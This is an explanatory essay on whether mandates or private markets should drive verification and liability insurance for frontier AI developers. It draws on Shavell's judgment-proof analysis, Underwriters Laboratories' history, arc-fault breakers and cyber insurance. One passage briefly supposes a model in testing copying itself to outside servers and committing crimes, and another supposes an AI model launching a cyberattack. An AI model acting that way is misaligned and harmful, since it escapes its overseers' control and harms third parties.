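# Government mandates and private markets for AI verification and insurance

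## Who checks an AI system, and who pays when it does harm

In verification, someone other than an AI system's developer checks whether the system or the company meets a stated safety requirement. Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to others it has harmed. Under a mandate, the law requires an AI company to undergo verification or carry insurance. Without a mandate, a company may still choose to do either. It might seek verification because its customers want proof of safety, because no insurer will sell it a policy otherwise, or because it expects the outside opinion to be worth the fee.

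The main companies at issue are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, the federal government has so far relied on the courts. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI czar David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. But courts have few precedents on who must pay when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) does damage, or on how careful a developer has to be. The user's instructions also shape what a model does, so the developer and the user can each blame the other.

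### Compulsory or voluntary, public or private

Whether a check on an AI company is mandatory or voluntary doesn't determine whether a public or a private body carries it out. Insurance is the clearest example. Nearly every US state requires car owners to carry insurance, as the law professor Weil (2026) notes in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, and private companies sell it. States also require employers to insure against injuries to their workers, and employers buy that cover from a private insurer or a state-run fund.

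For checks on safety, all four combinations exist:

- **Compulsory and public.** A drug company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration, a federal agency, has approved it.
- **Compulsory and private.** Under a law that the governor of Illinois signed in July 2026, large AI developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, starting in 2028, as the law firm Skadden explained in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).
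- **Voluntary and private.** In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies signed a White House accord that commits them to work with an "independent external auditor", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.
- **Voluntary and public.** Several developers have let the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, test models before release, though no British statute obliges them to.

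The two American AI examples are more alike than their labels suggest. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that no court will enforce it, but its text allows that the steps may later become law. Illinois added the audit to duties similar to those California and New York had already imposed. The core of all three states' laws is transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

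Making checks mandatory mostly affects which companies are checked, because a developer with something to hide can stay out of a voluntary scheme. The choice between a public and a private checker has more effect on the checker's expertise and on whom it has to satisfy.

### How liability, insurance and verification connect

If a court can order a company to pay for the damage it does, that damage becomes a cost to the company. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the standard account of how this affects the care a company takes. A party spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society does best when the cost of care plus the expected harm, x + p(x)h, is as small as possible. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for any accident it causes. A risk-neutral party with enough money to pay therefore faces that same sum, and self-interest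 leads it to choose the level of care that is best for society. Under a negligence rule, the injurer pays only if it took less care than the law requires.

Many companies would rather bear a small certain cost than a large uncertain one, so they pay an insurer a premium to take over the liability, up to a limit. If the chance of a $10 million claim is 1 in 100 a year, the insurer must charge at least $100,000 a year to break even, before its own expenses. If the true chance is 1 in 20, the insurer will lose an average of $400,000 a year at that premium. It therefore wants evidence of safety, which verification supplies, before it sets the premium. Cyber insurers already assess a client's security at length before they accept it, as Trout (2026) describes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*.

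An insurer without such evidence faces adverse selection, the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy the most cover when the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones. If it charges all developers the same average price, careless developers buy because the price is low for the risk they pose, while some careful developers drop out because it is too high for theirs. Claims per remaining customer rise, so the insurer raises its price and more careful developers leave.

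Once a policy is sold, the insurer faces moral hazard: the developer has less incentive to take care because someone else bears the loss. A developer with full cover and a fixed premium has no financial incentive to prevent the next accident. An audit before the contract does little about this, because the developer can become less careful once the auditor leaves. The insurer has to keep monitoring the developer or leave it with part of the loss through a deductible. *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2012) sorts the tools available to insurers into seven groups: risk-based pricing, underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms), contract design, claims management, loss-prevention services, research and education, and dealings with public regulators.

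How well these tools work depends on what the insurer can observe. Shavell contrasts a safety device, which an inspector can easily verify, with the quality of a nuclear plant's staff training, which is much harder to judge from outside. Policyholders take as much care as they should when insurers can observe and reward it, but insurance may increase overall risk when insurers can't. Much of the care an AI developer takes is also hard to observe. An outsider can more easily confirm that a developer ran a test than judge how hard its staff looked for problems or what they did about any they found.

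So far the argument has assumed that somebody with money at stake wants the system to be safe. Customers often do, because a faulty product hurts them first. Harm to third parties, people who are neither the developer nor its customers, is different. Weil gives the example of an AI model that carries out a cyberattack on a company without directly harming its own developer or user. The buyer of that model loses nothing and has little reason to pay extra for one that would not do it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews the economic literature on this point and finds that market pressure does part of liability's work when the victims are customers, and much less when they are strangers. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in the AI insurance business, which did not fund the research.)

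Without a mandate, customers may well pay for verification that an AI coding agent will not introduce bugs into their own systems, but they have far less reason to pay for checks that a model still in testing cannot copy itself to outside servers and commit crimes from there.

### When the damages exceed what the firm owns

A court cannot collect more money than a company has. A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court could award, so the threat of liability deters it too little.

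Suppose, for example, that a firm has $50 billion in assets, and that each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its AI systems will cause $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the firm can lose at most its $50 billion, so its expected payment is $50 million a year, a tenth of the expected harm. A safeguard that halved the chance of the accident and cost $100 million a year would be worth having, because it would cut expected harm by $250 million a year. But it would save the firm only $25 million a year, so an owner looking only at the money would leave it out.

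In Shavell's model, a firm spends x on care, and harm h occurs with probability p(x). If the firm's assets y are smaller than h, it minimises x + p(x)y instead of x + p(x)h, so the smaller y is, the less care it takes. The firm may also enter a business it should stay out of. A negligence rule reduces the problem because a firm that takes due care avoids liability altogether, which gives it a stronger reason to take that care. The rule helps less with AI than it might because courts have not yet settled what due care means for a frontier developer.

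Such a firm has little reason to buy insurance. Full cover in the invented example would cost at least $500 million a year, and nine-tenths of that would pay for damages the firm would never have had to pay itself. Shavell makes the same point with a person who has $30,000 and faces a possible $100,000 judgment. Seven-tenths of that person's premium would pay for somebody else's protection. People who dislike risk will buy full cover if their assets are large enough, and no cover if their assets are below a certain level. A party that is indifferent to risk will never buy insurance if its assets are less than the possible harm.

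Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay $1,000. If required to buy $500,000 of cover, they pay a premium of $5,000, which is much closer to the $10,000 of expected harm. Insurance also increases the reward for taking care if the insurer can observe that care. Cutting the chance of harm by a tenth of a percentage point saves the uninsured person $100 in expected payments and the insured person $500 in premiums.

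Compulsory insurance also has drawbacks. It will shut out some people whose activity does more good than harm but who cannot afford the premium. Where the insurer cannot observe care, compulsory insurance can also do worse than a rule requiring anyone who engages in the activity to have a minimum amount of assets, because that rule leaves the injurer's own money at risk. Shavell's model concerns individuals, though many of its conclusions should carry over to firms. The evidence from practice is limited but encouraging. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong signs of judgment-proof behaviour, and better outcomes where the law required insurance.

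The larger obstacle for AI is the limit on how much insurers can cover. According to Trout, one company can assemble at most about $20 billion of commercial liability cover. If the invented firm bought that much at a fair premium of $20 million a year, an accident would still wipe out all its assets, so its total expected cost would be $70 million, against $500 million of expected harm. Even if the insurer noticed the safeguard and halved the premium, installing it would save the firm $35 million and cost $100 million. If the possible harm were $60 billion instead, the same $20 billion of cover would close the gap between the firm's expected cost and the expected harm. Compulsory insurance therefore helps most when the harm is somewhat larger than the firm can pay, and very little when it is many times larger.

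How many developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident. Using figures from mid-2025, Trout thought it extremely unlikely that a $20 billion liability would bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, but quite plausible that it would bankrupt most of the smaller AI start-ups. No developer could pay for the largest accidents. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and suggests that a catastrophe involving AI could cost as much.

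### When the developer chooses and pays the checker

In most private verification schemes, the developer chooses and pays its own examiner. This is a weakness regardless of how rich the developer is.

Credit-rating agencies are the standard warning about private verification. They grade bonds and other securities by how likely the borrower is to repay, and investors rely on the grades. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks and other firms that issued securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. An agency that graded strictly risked losing the next job to a rival. Many securities backed by home loans received top grades, then lost much of their value when borrowers stopped paying. Weil expects AI developers to shop around for lenient private verifiers in the same way, so that competition, which is supposed to make verifiers better, will make them laxer.

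Making the check compulsory does not solve this problem. The binding Illinois law and the non-binding White House accord both have the developer hire its own auditor. A mandate may even add to the pressure on auditors to be lenient, since a company that wants only to satisfy the law has no use for a demanding one. Supporters of licensed private verifiers answer that the government can withdraw the licence of any that grade too leniently. Weil replies that an agency able to spot lenient grading would need much of the expertise that private verifiers were meant to supply because the government lacked it. Weil accepts that auditors have reputations to protect, although the rating agencies had them too. This is an argument from analogy, and the compulsory Illinois audits that might test it have not begun.

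Weil would have an insurer do the checking. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk has to pay the resulting claims, so it has a financial reason to judge accurately. That incentive stops at the policy limit, because the insurer doesn't pay for losses above it. Weil concedes that for extreme catastrophes the insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor.

### Whether insurers reduce harm

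Legal scholars disagree about whether insurers make the world safer in practice. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers can act as regulators, sometimes better than government does. In a condensed version for the Cato Institute, they argue that an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, lower its premiums and win customers. Once it has sold a policy, it keeps the savings from every accident avoided. An insurer can also be more flexible than an agency. The agency must decide whether to impose a precaution on everybody, while the insurer can offer a discount and let each customer decide whether the precaution is worth it. For example, car insurers often take 20 percent off for drivers who fit a LoJack, a transmitter that helps recover stolen cars. Pollution insurers send engineers to inspect how landfills are built.

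Ben-Shahar and Logue's best evidence comes from workplace injuries. Insurers adjust an employer's premium based on its claims record, and the two report some direct evidence that this has improved safety, especially at larger firms. But workplace injuries are common, so an insurer can learn a lot about how careful a large employer is from its record. An insurer covering a frontier developer against catastrophe would have no such record.

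Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz disagreed in 2022, arguing that insurers often do not reduce harm. In Trout's summary of the sceptics' examples, insurers have failed to control moral hazard, underpriced risk to gain market share, and even encouraged policyholders to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. A sceptic can accept every discount and inspection on Ben-Shahar and Logue's list and still doubt that insurance reduces harm, because insurance weakens the policyholder's reason to be careful. An inspection that only restores that reason leaves the public no safer than if the firm had never bought the policy.

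The effect of insurance therefore depends largely on how the firm would behave without it. A firm that would have to pay in full for its accidents already has good reason to take care, so preserving that incentive would be a good result for its insurer. A judgment-proof firm, which can't pay for all the harm it might cause, has too little reason to take care. An insurer has room to improve that firm's behavior, and Trout's framework for frontier AI builds on gaps of this kind. Both camps accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm.

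They disagree about whether AI will be one of those cases. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that pushes firms to become safer. Trout replies that insurers can gather evidence on AI unusually cheaply by attacking a live system to find its weak points, which is far harder with a nuclear power plant. But Trout grants that the technology is changing so fast that insurers know much less than the developers they cover, and past losses are a poor guide to future ones.

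## Electrical safety and Underwriters Laboratories

Supporters of private checks on AI often point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests electrical goods and other products against safety standards and lets manufacturers put its mark on those that pass. Fire insurers paid to start it in 1894, though they were not legally required to. They had little experience with electricity, but they already had to pay when faulty wiring burned down a building they insured.

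### Who paid for the tests

Local insurers worried about the huge, untried electrical system at Chicago's 1893 world's fair, and William Merrill, a young engineer, inspected it for them. Merrill wanted a permanent laboratory. The fire insurers' board in Boston had already rejected the idea, according to *A Symbol of Safety* (Brearley, 1923), an admiring book whose copyright UL held. Two regional insurers' associations agreed to back it, and Merrill started above a fire patrol station with two employees and $350 of equipment, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. The first test, in March 1894, was of an asbestos paper that its maker described as non-absorbent and non-combustible. Merrill found that it didn't burn but soaked up water, which made it unsuitable as insulation.

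Brearley described the insurers' motive as "pure self-interest". By the early 1920s, American fire insurers carried about $80 billion of cover, and they needed to know which products caused fires to set sensible premiums. Sharing one laboratory also settled disputes between engineers in different cities, who had issued conflicting reports on the danger of acetylene gas until the insurers moved all the testing to Chicago.

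The National Board of Fire Underwriters, an insurers' association, later became UL's main sponsor and paid for a new building in 1903. Manufacturers paid fees for the tests, as they still do. According to *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc.* (Wernick 2018), those fees began to cover UL's costs in about 1916, and the insurers ended their direct support.

### How a product gets the mark

In the 1920s, a manufacturer first discussed its product with UL's engineers, who often suggested changes. The engineers then tried to make the product fail under conditions worse than most owners would create. They turned one batch of electrical switches on and off 6,000 times, and dropped red-hot safes from the height of a third storey onto a pile of bricks. A council of experienced specialists reviewed the results before UL granted a mark.

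The inspectors then went to the factory, because a manufacturer could submit a good sample and sell something worse. *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012) reprints a 1914 speech in which Merrill said that 60 percent of the work now took place outside the laboratory. UL had inspectors at about 1,000 factories, and some of their visits were unannounced. In some industries, UL also retested goods that customers had been using for months or years. A manufacturer could not change a product, even to improve it, without consulting UL first.

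Brearley describes a company with twelve inspected plants that considered UL's visits unnecessary because it thought its own rules were stricter. UL's inspectors found that none of the company's own inspectors were rejecting defective goods. The company took three years to fix everything.

UL also writes the standards it tests against, and had published more than 500 by 1990 (Cheit 1990, *Setting Safety Standards*). Its mark certifies that a product meets the standard, not that it is the safest on sale.

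### From a private mark to a public code

Demand for UL's mark came first from people who sold, bought or insured the goods. At a Brooklyn auction in 1922, electrical dealers bid $10 a hundred for a case of receptacles after the auctioneer told them UL had approved it. When they learned that UL hadn't, the best bid was $4. In the 1920s, aircraft owners also needed a UL certificate to get insurance. Large retailers such as J. C. Penney later wrote private safety standards into their purchase orders. Cheit quotes a common remark in the trade that nobody could market an electric appliance in America without a UL listing.

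Public codes then turned parts of this commercial pressure into law. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private non-profit, publishes the National Electrical Code, a model set of rules for wiring. The code is binding only where a state or city has adopted it, but most have done so, and local inspectors enforce it. Where the code calls for a "listed" product, an approved laboratory such as UL must have certified it. Building codes work similarly. Nearly every state requires smoke alarms that meet a UL standard, according to UL Standards & Engagement. Private bodies therefore write the standards and test the products, while government makes some of those standards and tests compulsory.

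### The case of arc-fault circuit interrupters

An electric arc is a discharge across a gap, for instance where a nail has damaged a cable or a connection has worked loose. It can reach several thousand degrees Celsius and set fire to nearby materials. An ordinary circuit breaker often doesn't trip, because it responds only to excessive current, and an arc at a loose connection draws no more current than the lamp or heater on that circuit.

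Making ordinary breakers more sensitive would not have solved the problem. Lee, Trotta and King's *New Technology for Preventing Residential Electrical Fires* describes UL's tests of 1,590 outlets in 80 homes. A breaker that tripped instantly at 75 amperes would have detected a short circuit at every outlet, but it would also have cut the power more often when an appliance drew a harmless surge as it started. An arc-fault circuit interrupter instead monitors the pattern of the current to distinguish dangerous arcs, which are erratic, from the small, regularly repeating arcs that light switches and motors make. It must cut the power if it detects eight half-cycles of arcing (each lasting about 1/120 of a second) within half a second.

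*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) uses the arc-fault circuit interrupter to show how a private standard can become law. It dates UL's standard for the device, UL 1699, to late 1996, and the code requirement to 1999. The 1996 date seems to be a mistake. *Electrical Fires and Arc-Fault Circuit Interrupter Protection* (IBHS, 2017) says that UL finalised the standard in 1999, and *Arc-Fault Circuit Interrupters* (Dini, 2001) describes a UL research report of March 1996 that later served as a basis for it. The 1999 edition of the electrical code included the device, but the rule took effect only in January 2002, and at first only for bedroom circuits in new homes. Later editions extended it to most living areas, and to older homes when somebody replaces or extends the wiring.

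The first devices went on sale in 1997, so the market had only about two years to adopt them before the decision to require them in the code. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency, started the work, not insurers. It sponsored UL's research in 1994 and 1995, which identified arc detection as the most promising way to prevent such fires. This case therefore shows a private laboratory working well with government, but it provides little evidence of what insurers or customers would have achieved alone.

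### What happened to the number of fires

Home fires involving electrical failure fell 27 percent, from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, according to Trout and colleagues. They also cite CPSC engineers' estimate that the device could prevent at least half of electrical fires. The device probably accounts for only a small part of the fall, because the rule mostly affected new homes. If a fifth of homes had full protection by 2019, all homes were otherwise equally at risk, and the device prevented half of electrical fires, it would have reduced the total by only 10 percent.

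Even that is probably too generous. The National Association of Home Builders, which opposes the requirement, argues in *Arc-Fault Circuit Interrupters (AFCIs)* that these fires happen overwhelmingly in older homes, and that other changes to codes and products since the 1990s have also made new homes safer. The builders have an interest in saying so, but if they are right, the device went mainly into the homes that needed it least. The number of home electrical fires had also begun to fall long before the device existed, from a peak of 75,000 in 1980, according to an NFPA figure reported by Electrical News.

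The estimate that the device could prevent half of electrical fires is uncertain. Lee and colleagues cite an insurance company's 1994 survey of 660 electrical fires, which attributed about a third of them to arcing, while IBHS puts the share at 65 percent or more. If the share is a third, the device could not prevent half even if it stopped every arc in time. Sometimes the first arc also starts a fire before the device reacts.

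More recent figures don't show a clear benefit either. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Residential Building Fire Causes (2014-2023)* reports a 2 percent rise in fires from electrical malfunction over that decade, to 23,700 in 2023, while the number of protected homes grew. This series counts fires differently from the one Trout and colleagues use, so the totals are not comparable. None of this shows that the device fails. To measure its effect, researchers would have to compare similar homes with and without it.

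### Is UL a good model for frontier AI?

Weil argues that UL earned its authority while it answered to insurers who lost money when it made a mistake. A verifier that an AI developer hires doesn't answer to anyone with that stake in its accuracy, so he thinks UL's admirers draw the wrong lesson from it.

UL's early history supports him, but its growth fits the argument less well. UL issued about 50 million labels in all of 1915 and about 50 million a month in 1922, a roughly twelvefold increase over the years in which insurers stopped funding UL. Insurers still relied on its findings to set premiums, which suggests that having somebody with money at risk use the results mattered more than who paid for the tests. A private AI verifier could meet that condition while charging developers, as long as an insurer with a lot to lose relied on its reports.

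UL also had some protection against the pressure that ruined the credit ratings of the 2000s. It did face that pressure. One grateful manufacturer gave four UL engineers a thousand-dollar watch each, and UL's president made him take them back. But a manufacturer who found UL too strict had few other places to go. Even after the federal government authorised more than ten laboratories to certify electrical products for workplaces, UL kept at least 80 percent of the market for listing appliances, according to In Compliance's *Lenny and Goliath*. Many of UL's rivals also test against its standards, so they can compete on price and speed but have less room to compete on leniency. AI verifiers would lack that restraint if each chose its own standard.

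Weil also argues that manufacturers can pay for UL's tests without compromising them, because an appliance's buyers are usually the people it would hurt, so they want strict tests. Frontier AI lacks this safeguard when the people it harms are third parties.

The Brooklyn dealers, who paid more than twice as much for goods they thought UL had approved, behaved as Weil would expect, but buyers of electric irons did not. Irons went on sale in 1912 and became very popular, although the early models often started fires and UL did not list a flat iron until 1926. Until then, buyers took the risk themselves. The mark did not guarantee safety either. The Los Angeles Times' *UL Drawing Fire on Product-Safety Tests* (1999) reported that a number of products UL had approved, including space heaters, halogen lamps and toasters, had turned out to be unsafe. Customers who want a safe product still can't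 see how well it was tested.

The person who buys an arc-fault device is often not the person it protects, because a builder chooses the circuit breakers for a new house and another family usually lives in it. IBHS put the extra cost at $400 to $470 for a typical new home in 2017, about 0.15 percent of the median price, yet the builders' association still calls the devices an unnecessary expense. If demand for safety can weaken even when the buyer and the likely victim are as closely connected as a builder and a home's occupants, Weil is right to expect weaker demand when an AI system harms strangers.

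### How compulsory car insurance changes the incentive

Car insurance deals with a similar gap by law. Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a private body that tests and rates vehicles, including on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Pedestrians don't choose the cars that hit them, and a driver has less reason to pay for their safety than for his own.

Suppose a driver with $5,000 in savings injures a pedestrian, who wins $50,000 in court. If the driver has no insurance, the pedestrian collects at most $5,000 and no insurer loses anything. If the law requires the driver to carry $50,000 of liability cover, an insurer pays the whole claim. Across millions of drivers, this requirement gives insurers a large financial interest in knowing which cars injure pedestrians. Weil argues that this interest keeps the institute's ratings honest, and he would require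 AI developers to carry insurance for the same reason.

The law requires drivers to buy insurance, but insurers fund the institute voluntarily. Their interest in safety is limited because they can profit from insuring a dangerous car if they charge enough. Compulsory insurance therefore gives them a stronger reason to measure the danger accurately than to reduce it.

Fire insurers did not need such a law to back UL, because owners already wanted to protect their own buildings. Fire was also an easier subject than AI. Fires were common and visible, so insurers could see their losses and trace many of them to particular products. An engineer could reproduce the hazard on a bench in Chicago and expect the same result in New York. Light switches changed rarely enough that their makers could reasonably consult UL before each change. AI developers change their products much more often, and Trout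 and colleagues accept that standards for AI agents would need far faster updates. Public codes eventually reached builders and owners who would not have asked for the UL mark themselves, but these codes were even slower. The arc-fault rule, for example, took effect about eight years after the federal research began.

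## Cyber insurance without a mandate

Cyber insurance covers losses from data breaches, ransomware and other attacks on computer systems, including what the policyholder owes to people whose data it lost. No general law makes American companies buy it, though some customers demand it in their contracts. Cyber insurance is the closest test so far of how a voluntary market might handle AI, because insurers had to price a digital risk that few of them understood and that kept changing.

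Disclosure laws helped create demand for cyber insurance. In 2002 California became the first state to require companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal information, though companies could still choose whether to insure against such thefts. Victims sued, and insurers began to sell cover for the lawsuits, according to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). The paper cites a 2015 study in which the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs and only $170,000 on notifying victims.

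### What officials hoped for in 2012

On October 22, 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security held a workshop for insurers, companies and other interested groups. The department wanted to know what stopped insurers from selling better "first-party" policies, which cover the policyholder's own losses, to more customers at lower prices.

Officials wanted a bigger market because they expected it to make companies more secure. They had in mind something like fire insurance, where owners install sprinklers to get cover. Insurers would learn from their claims which security measures worked and offer discounts to companies that used them. Insurers could also update their terms every year, while a government agency might take many years to issue one regulation.

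The participants saw at once that a lack of actuarial data was an obstacle, according to *Cybersecurity Insurance Reports* by CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. Insurers use these records of past losses to estimate future ones. The industry proposed a shared, anonymous database of incidents. Its success would depend on victims' willingness to describe their own security failings, as Castelli (2015) reported in *DHS panel identifies information-sharing categories to support cyber insurance*. Five years later, CISA was still discussing the idea with insurers and security officers, according to a December 2020 copy of its *Cybersecurity Insurance*. Major insurers set up a data-sharing company, CyberAcuView, in 2021.

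### Questionnaires, silent policies and ransomware

*A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) divides the market's history into a period of experimentation, one centred on data breaches and one centred on ransomware. Insurers usually assessed applicants with long questionnaires, asking whether they encrypted their data, installed software updates regularly and had a plan for responding to an attack.

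Some of the largest cyber losses fell on insurers that had not meant to cover them. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread around the world and cost insurers about $3 billion. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies and settled with the last of its insurers in January 2024. Insurers call this "silent cyber", because the policies neither mentioned cyber losses nor clearly excluded them. It also affected general liability and marine cargo policies, and the industry took three years to deal with it, according to Failure First's *The Insurance Industry’s Next Silent Crisis*. Some cyber policies are now silent about AI in the same way, as Phillips (2026) notes in *The Cyber Insurance Industry’s AI Blind Spot*.

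Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand money to unlock them, then caused claims to jump in 2019 and 2020. Insurers had not predicted the increase, and they doubled or tripled the premiums of many policyholders, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). Insurers also came to agree on some minimum requirements, including multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, and software that monitors laptops and servers for signs of an intruder.

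Researchers disagree about whether insurers should have seen the losses coming. Trout blames the COVID-19 pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected systems and let criminals exploit the public's fear. Premiums and claims later returned to more normal levels, which fits this explanation. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the jump to 2019, before the pandemic. In later work, Trout and colleagues also argue that insurers could have reduced the surge if they had spread measures like multi-factor authentication much earlier.

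### Why insurers struggled to improve security

An insurer has to know which measures prevent losses before it can reward good security. Cyber insurers had little data on this because companies did not have to report most incidents other than breaches of personal data. Most companies did not disclose these incidents voluntarily, because they wanted to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits.

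The records that insurers did have went out of date because attackers, unlike fires, adapt to the defenses used against them. When more companies kept backup copies of their files, ransomware gangs began to steal the data as well and threaten to publish it. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that insurance can also encourage the crime, because a victim whose insurer will pay the ransom is a more attractive target.

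Insurers also had trouble checking what customers told them. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication and still have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. A technical inspection might find those accounts, but it costs money and annoys the customer. Brokers and clients pressed for a quick, easy process, and an insurer that insisted on more risked losing the sale to a competitor, so many insurers kept using questionnaires they knew were inaccurate.

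As a result, most insurers based their premiums on a company's revenue and industry. Two retailers with the same sales would pay about the same, even if one spent far more on security. The careful retailer would still suffer fewer attacks, but much of the saving would go to its insurer.

Lawyers made it harder to learn from cyberattacks. A company that suspects a breach now often calls a lawyer before it calls a security firm or its insurer, according to Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2022), in *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?* Many of these lawyers call themselves "breach coaches" and run the whole response. Insurers often supply these lawyers.

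The lawyers' main concern is the lawsuit that may follow. If an investigator writes that the company had known about the weakness for a year and done nothing, customers who sue could use that report to prove negligence. American law protects some communications with lawyers, and some documents prepared for a court case, from disclosure to the other side. A company can claim that protection more easily if a lawyer is in charge of the investigation.

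*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with lawyers and with security, risk and insurance professionals. It found that lawyers limit what investigators write down, and that this often damages their clients' long-term security. Trout adds that lawyers sometimes stop investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked.

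The insurer's claims file may then record what the attack cost but not which safeguard failed. This can still make financial sense for the insurer, because secrecy lowers the cost of the current claim, while a better understanding of attacks would also help all its competitors. Trout, who is otherwise much more hopeful about insurance, agrees that only a change in the law can fix this. He points out that breach-notification laws made it harder for companies to hide incidents, and that insurers and their customers then put more effort into preventing harm.

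### Requirements, scans and discounts

Insurers have nevertheless improved their methods. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, notes that insurers now require basic security measures and may include monitoring and alerts with a policy. The requirement for multi-factor authentication is probably the best example of insurers changing what companies do. Insurers can demand this specific measure from every customer without calculating how much it reduces each one's risk.

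Many insurers also scan their customers' systems from the internet, looking for out-of-date software and other openings that an attacker could find. A scan takes minutes and doesn't rely on the customer's own description, which answers part of the complaint about questionnaires. Insurers can repeat it throughout the year and warn the customer about new weaknesses. Partnerships with cloud companies, which already hold much of the relevant information, have made these checks cheaper. But an outside scan can't show whether staff would notice an intruder or whether the backups would work. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, is more critical, saying that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify what customers claimed.

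Some insurers also offer discounts of up to 25 percent to customers with excellent security. This can be compatible with Schwarcz and Wolff's account of pricing, because an insurer can set a basic price from revenue and industry and then adjust it for security. The maximum discount is also weak evidence of what a typical customer gets.

Even the full discount may be too small to persuade a company to improve its monitoring. A company that pays a $40,000 premium would save $10,000 a year, only a fifth of the bill if better monitoring costs $50,000 a year. The losses it would bear itself give it a stronger reason to act, since insurance covers only 28 percent of an insured business's losses in the average breach, according to Trout and colleagues.

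### What loss ratios say about security

The main statistical evidence in the insurers' favour comes from loss ratios, the share of earned premiums that insurers pay out in claims. Trout gives 40 to 60 percent as the usual target. A ratio above 90 percent suggests that the insurer charged too little or had an unexpectedly bad year, and one below 40 percent suggests that it may be charging too much.

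Trout and colleagues, several of whom work for insurers, compared the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups. The quartile with the lowest loss ratios averaged 29 percent over eight years. During the ransomware surge, the gap between the best and worst quartiles grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. Trout and colleagues argue that accurate pricing alone can't explain such differences. They credit careful choice of customers, required security measures and advice on preventing losses.

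Only the last two make anyone safer. Suppose 100 companies each pay an annual premium of $20,000. Half are careful and cost their insurers an average of $6,000 a year in claims, while the careless half cost an average of $18,000. An insurer that covered all 100 would have a loss ratio of 60 percent. Now suppose one insurer uses scans to find and cover only the careful companies, and a rival covers the rest. The first insurer's loss ratio will be 30 percent and the rival's will be 90 percent, but total claims will still be $1.2 million because choosing customers this way doesn't prevent any attacks.

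Customer selection can also explain why the gap grew in 2020. If a wave of ransomware doubles the careless companies' claims and leaves the careful companies' claims unchanged, the rival's loss ratio rises to 180 percent while the first insurer's stays at 30 percent. High prices and narrow cover also lower the ratio. With only five insurers in each quarter, some of the difference will be due to luck.

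Selection can still improve security indirectly. If the rival insurer notices its losses and refuses to renew policies until its customers turn on multi-factor authentication, total claims will fall. To measure that effect, researchers would need to follow the same companies before and after their insurers required security measures.

Trout also notes that the industry's loss ratio was only 32.4 percent in 2017, the year of NotPetya, and takes this as a sign that cyber insurers had priced in major attacks. But some of that year's damage led to claims on property policies like Merck's, which the cyber figures don't include.

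A German survey offers somewhat better evidence because it compares losses directly. Cyber losses grew by about 70 percent over four years among insured businesses and by 250 percent across the whole economy. Trout and colleagues take these figures from a report by Allianz, which sells cyber insurance. A price rise can't produce this difference, but selection can, since insurers may have turned away the companies whose losses were about to grow fastest.

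### Would AI insurance go the same way?

Schwarcz and Wolff think AI insurance would repeat the problems of cyber insurance. If lawmakers make AI companies liable for more of the harm they cause, those companies will buy insurance, and insurers will decide which precautions to reward. But companies rarely have to report AI incidents, so insurers will again lack data. If a criminal uses an AI model to write malware, the victim and its insurer may never find out that AI was involved. Experts also disagree about which safeguards work, and few insurers employ people who could inspect an AI system. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore expect insurers to set prices by revenue and industry, and to favour lawyers and symbolic safeguards, which reduce the chance of losing a lawsuit more than the chance of an accident.

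They allow for exceptions such as crashes involving self-driving cars, which are visible and common enough for insurers to study. They also accept that many AI failures are accidents, which don't adapt as human attackers do, although the technology may change too fast for this to help much.

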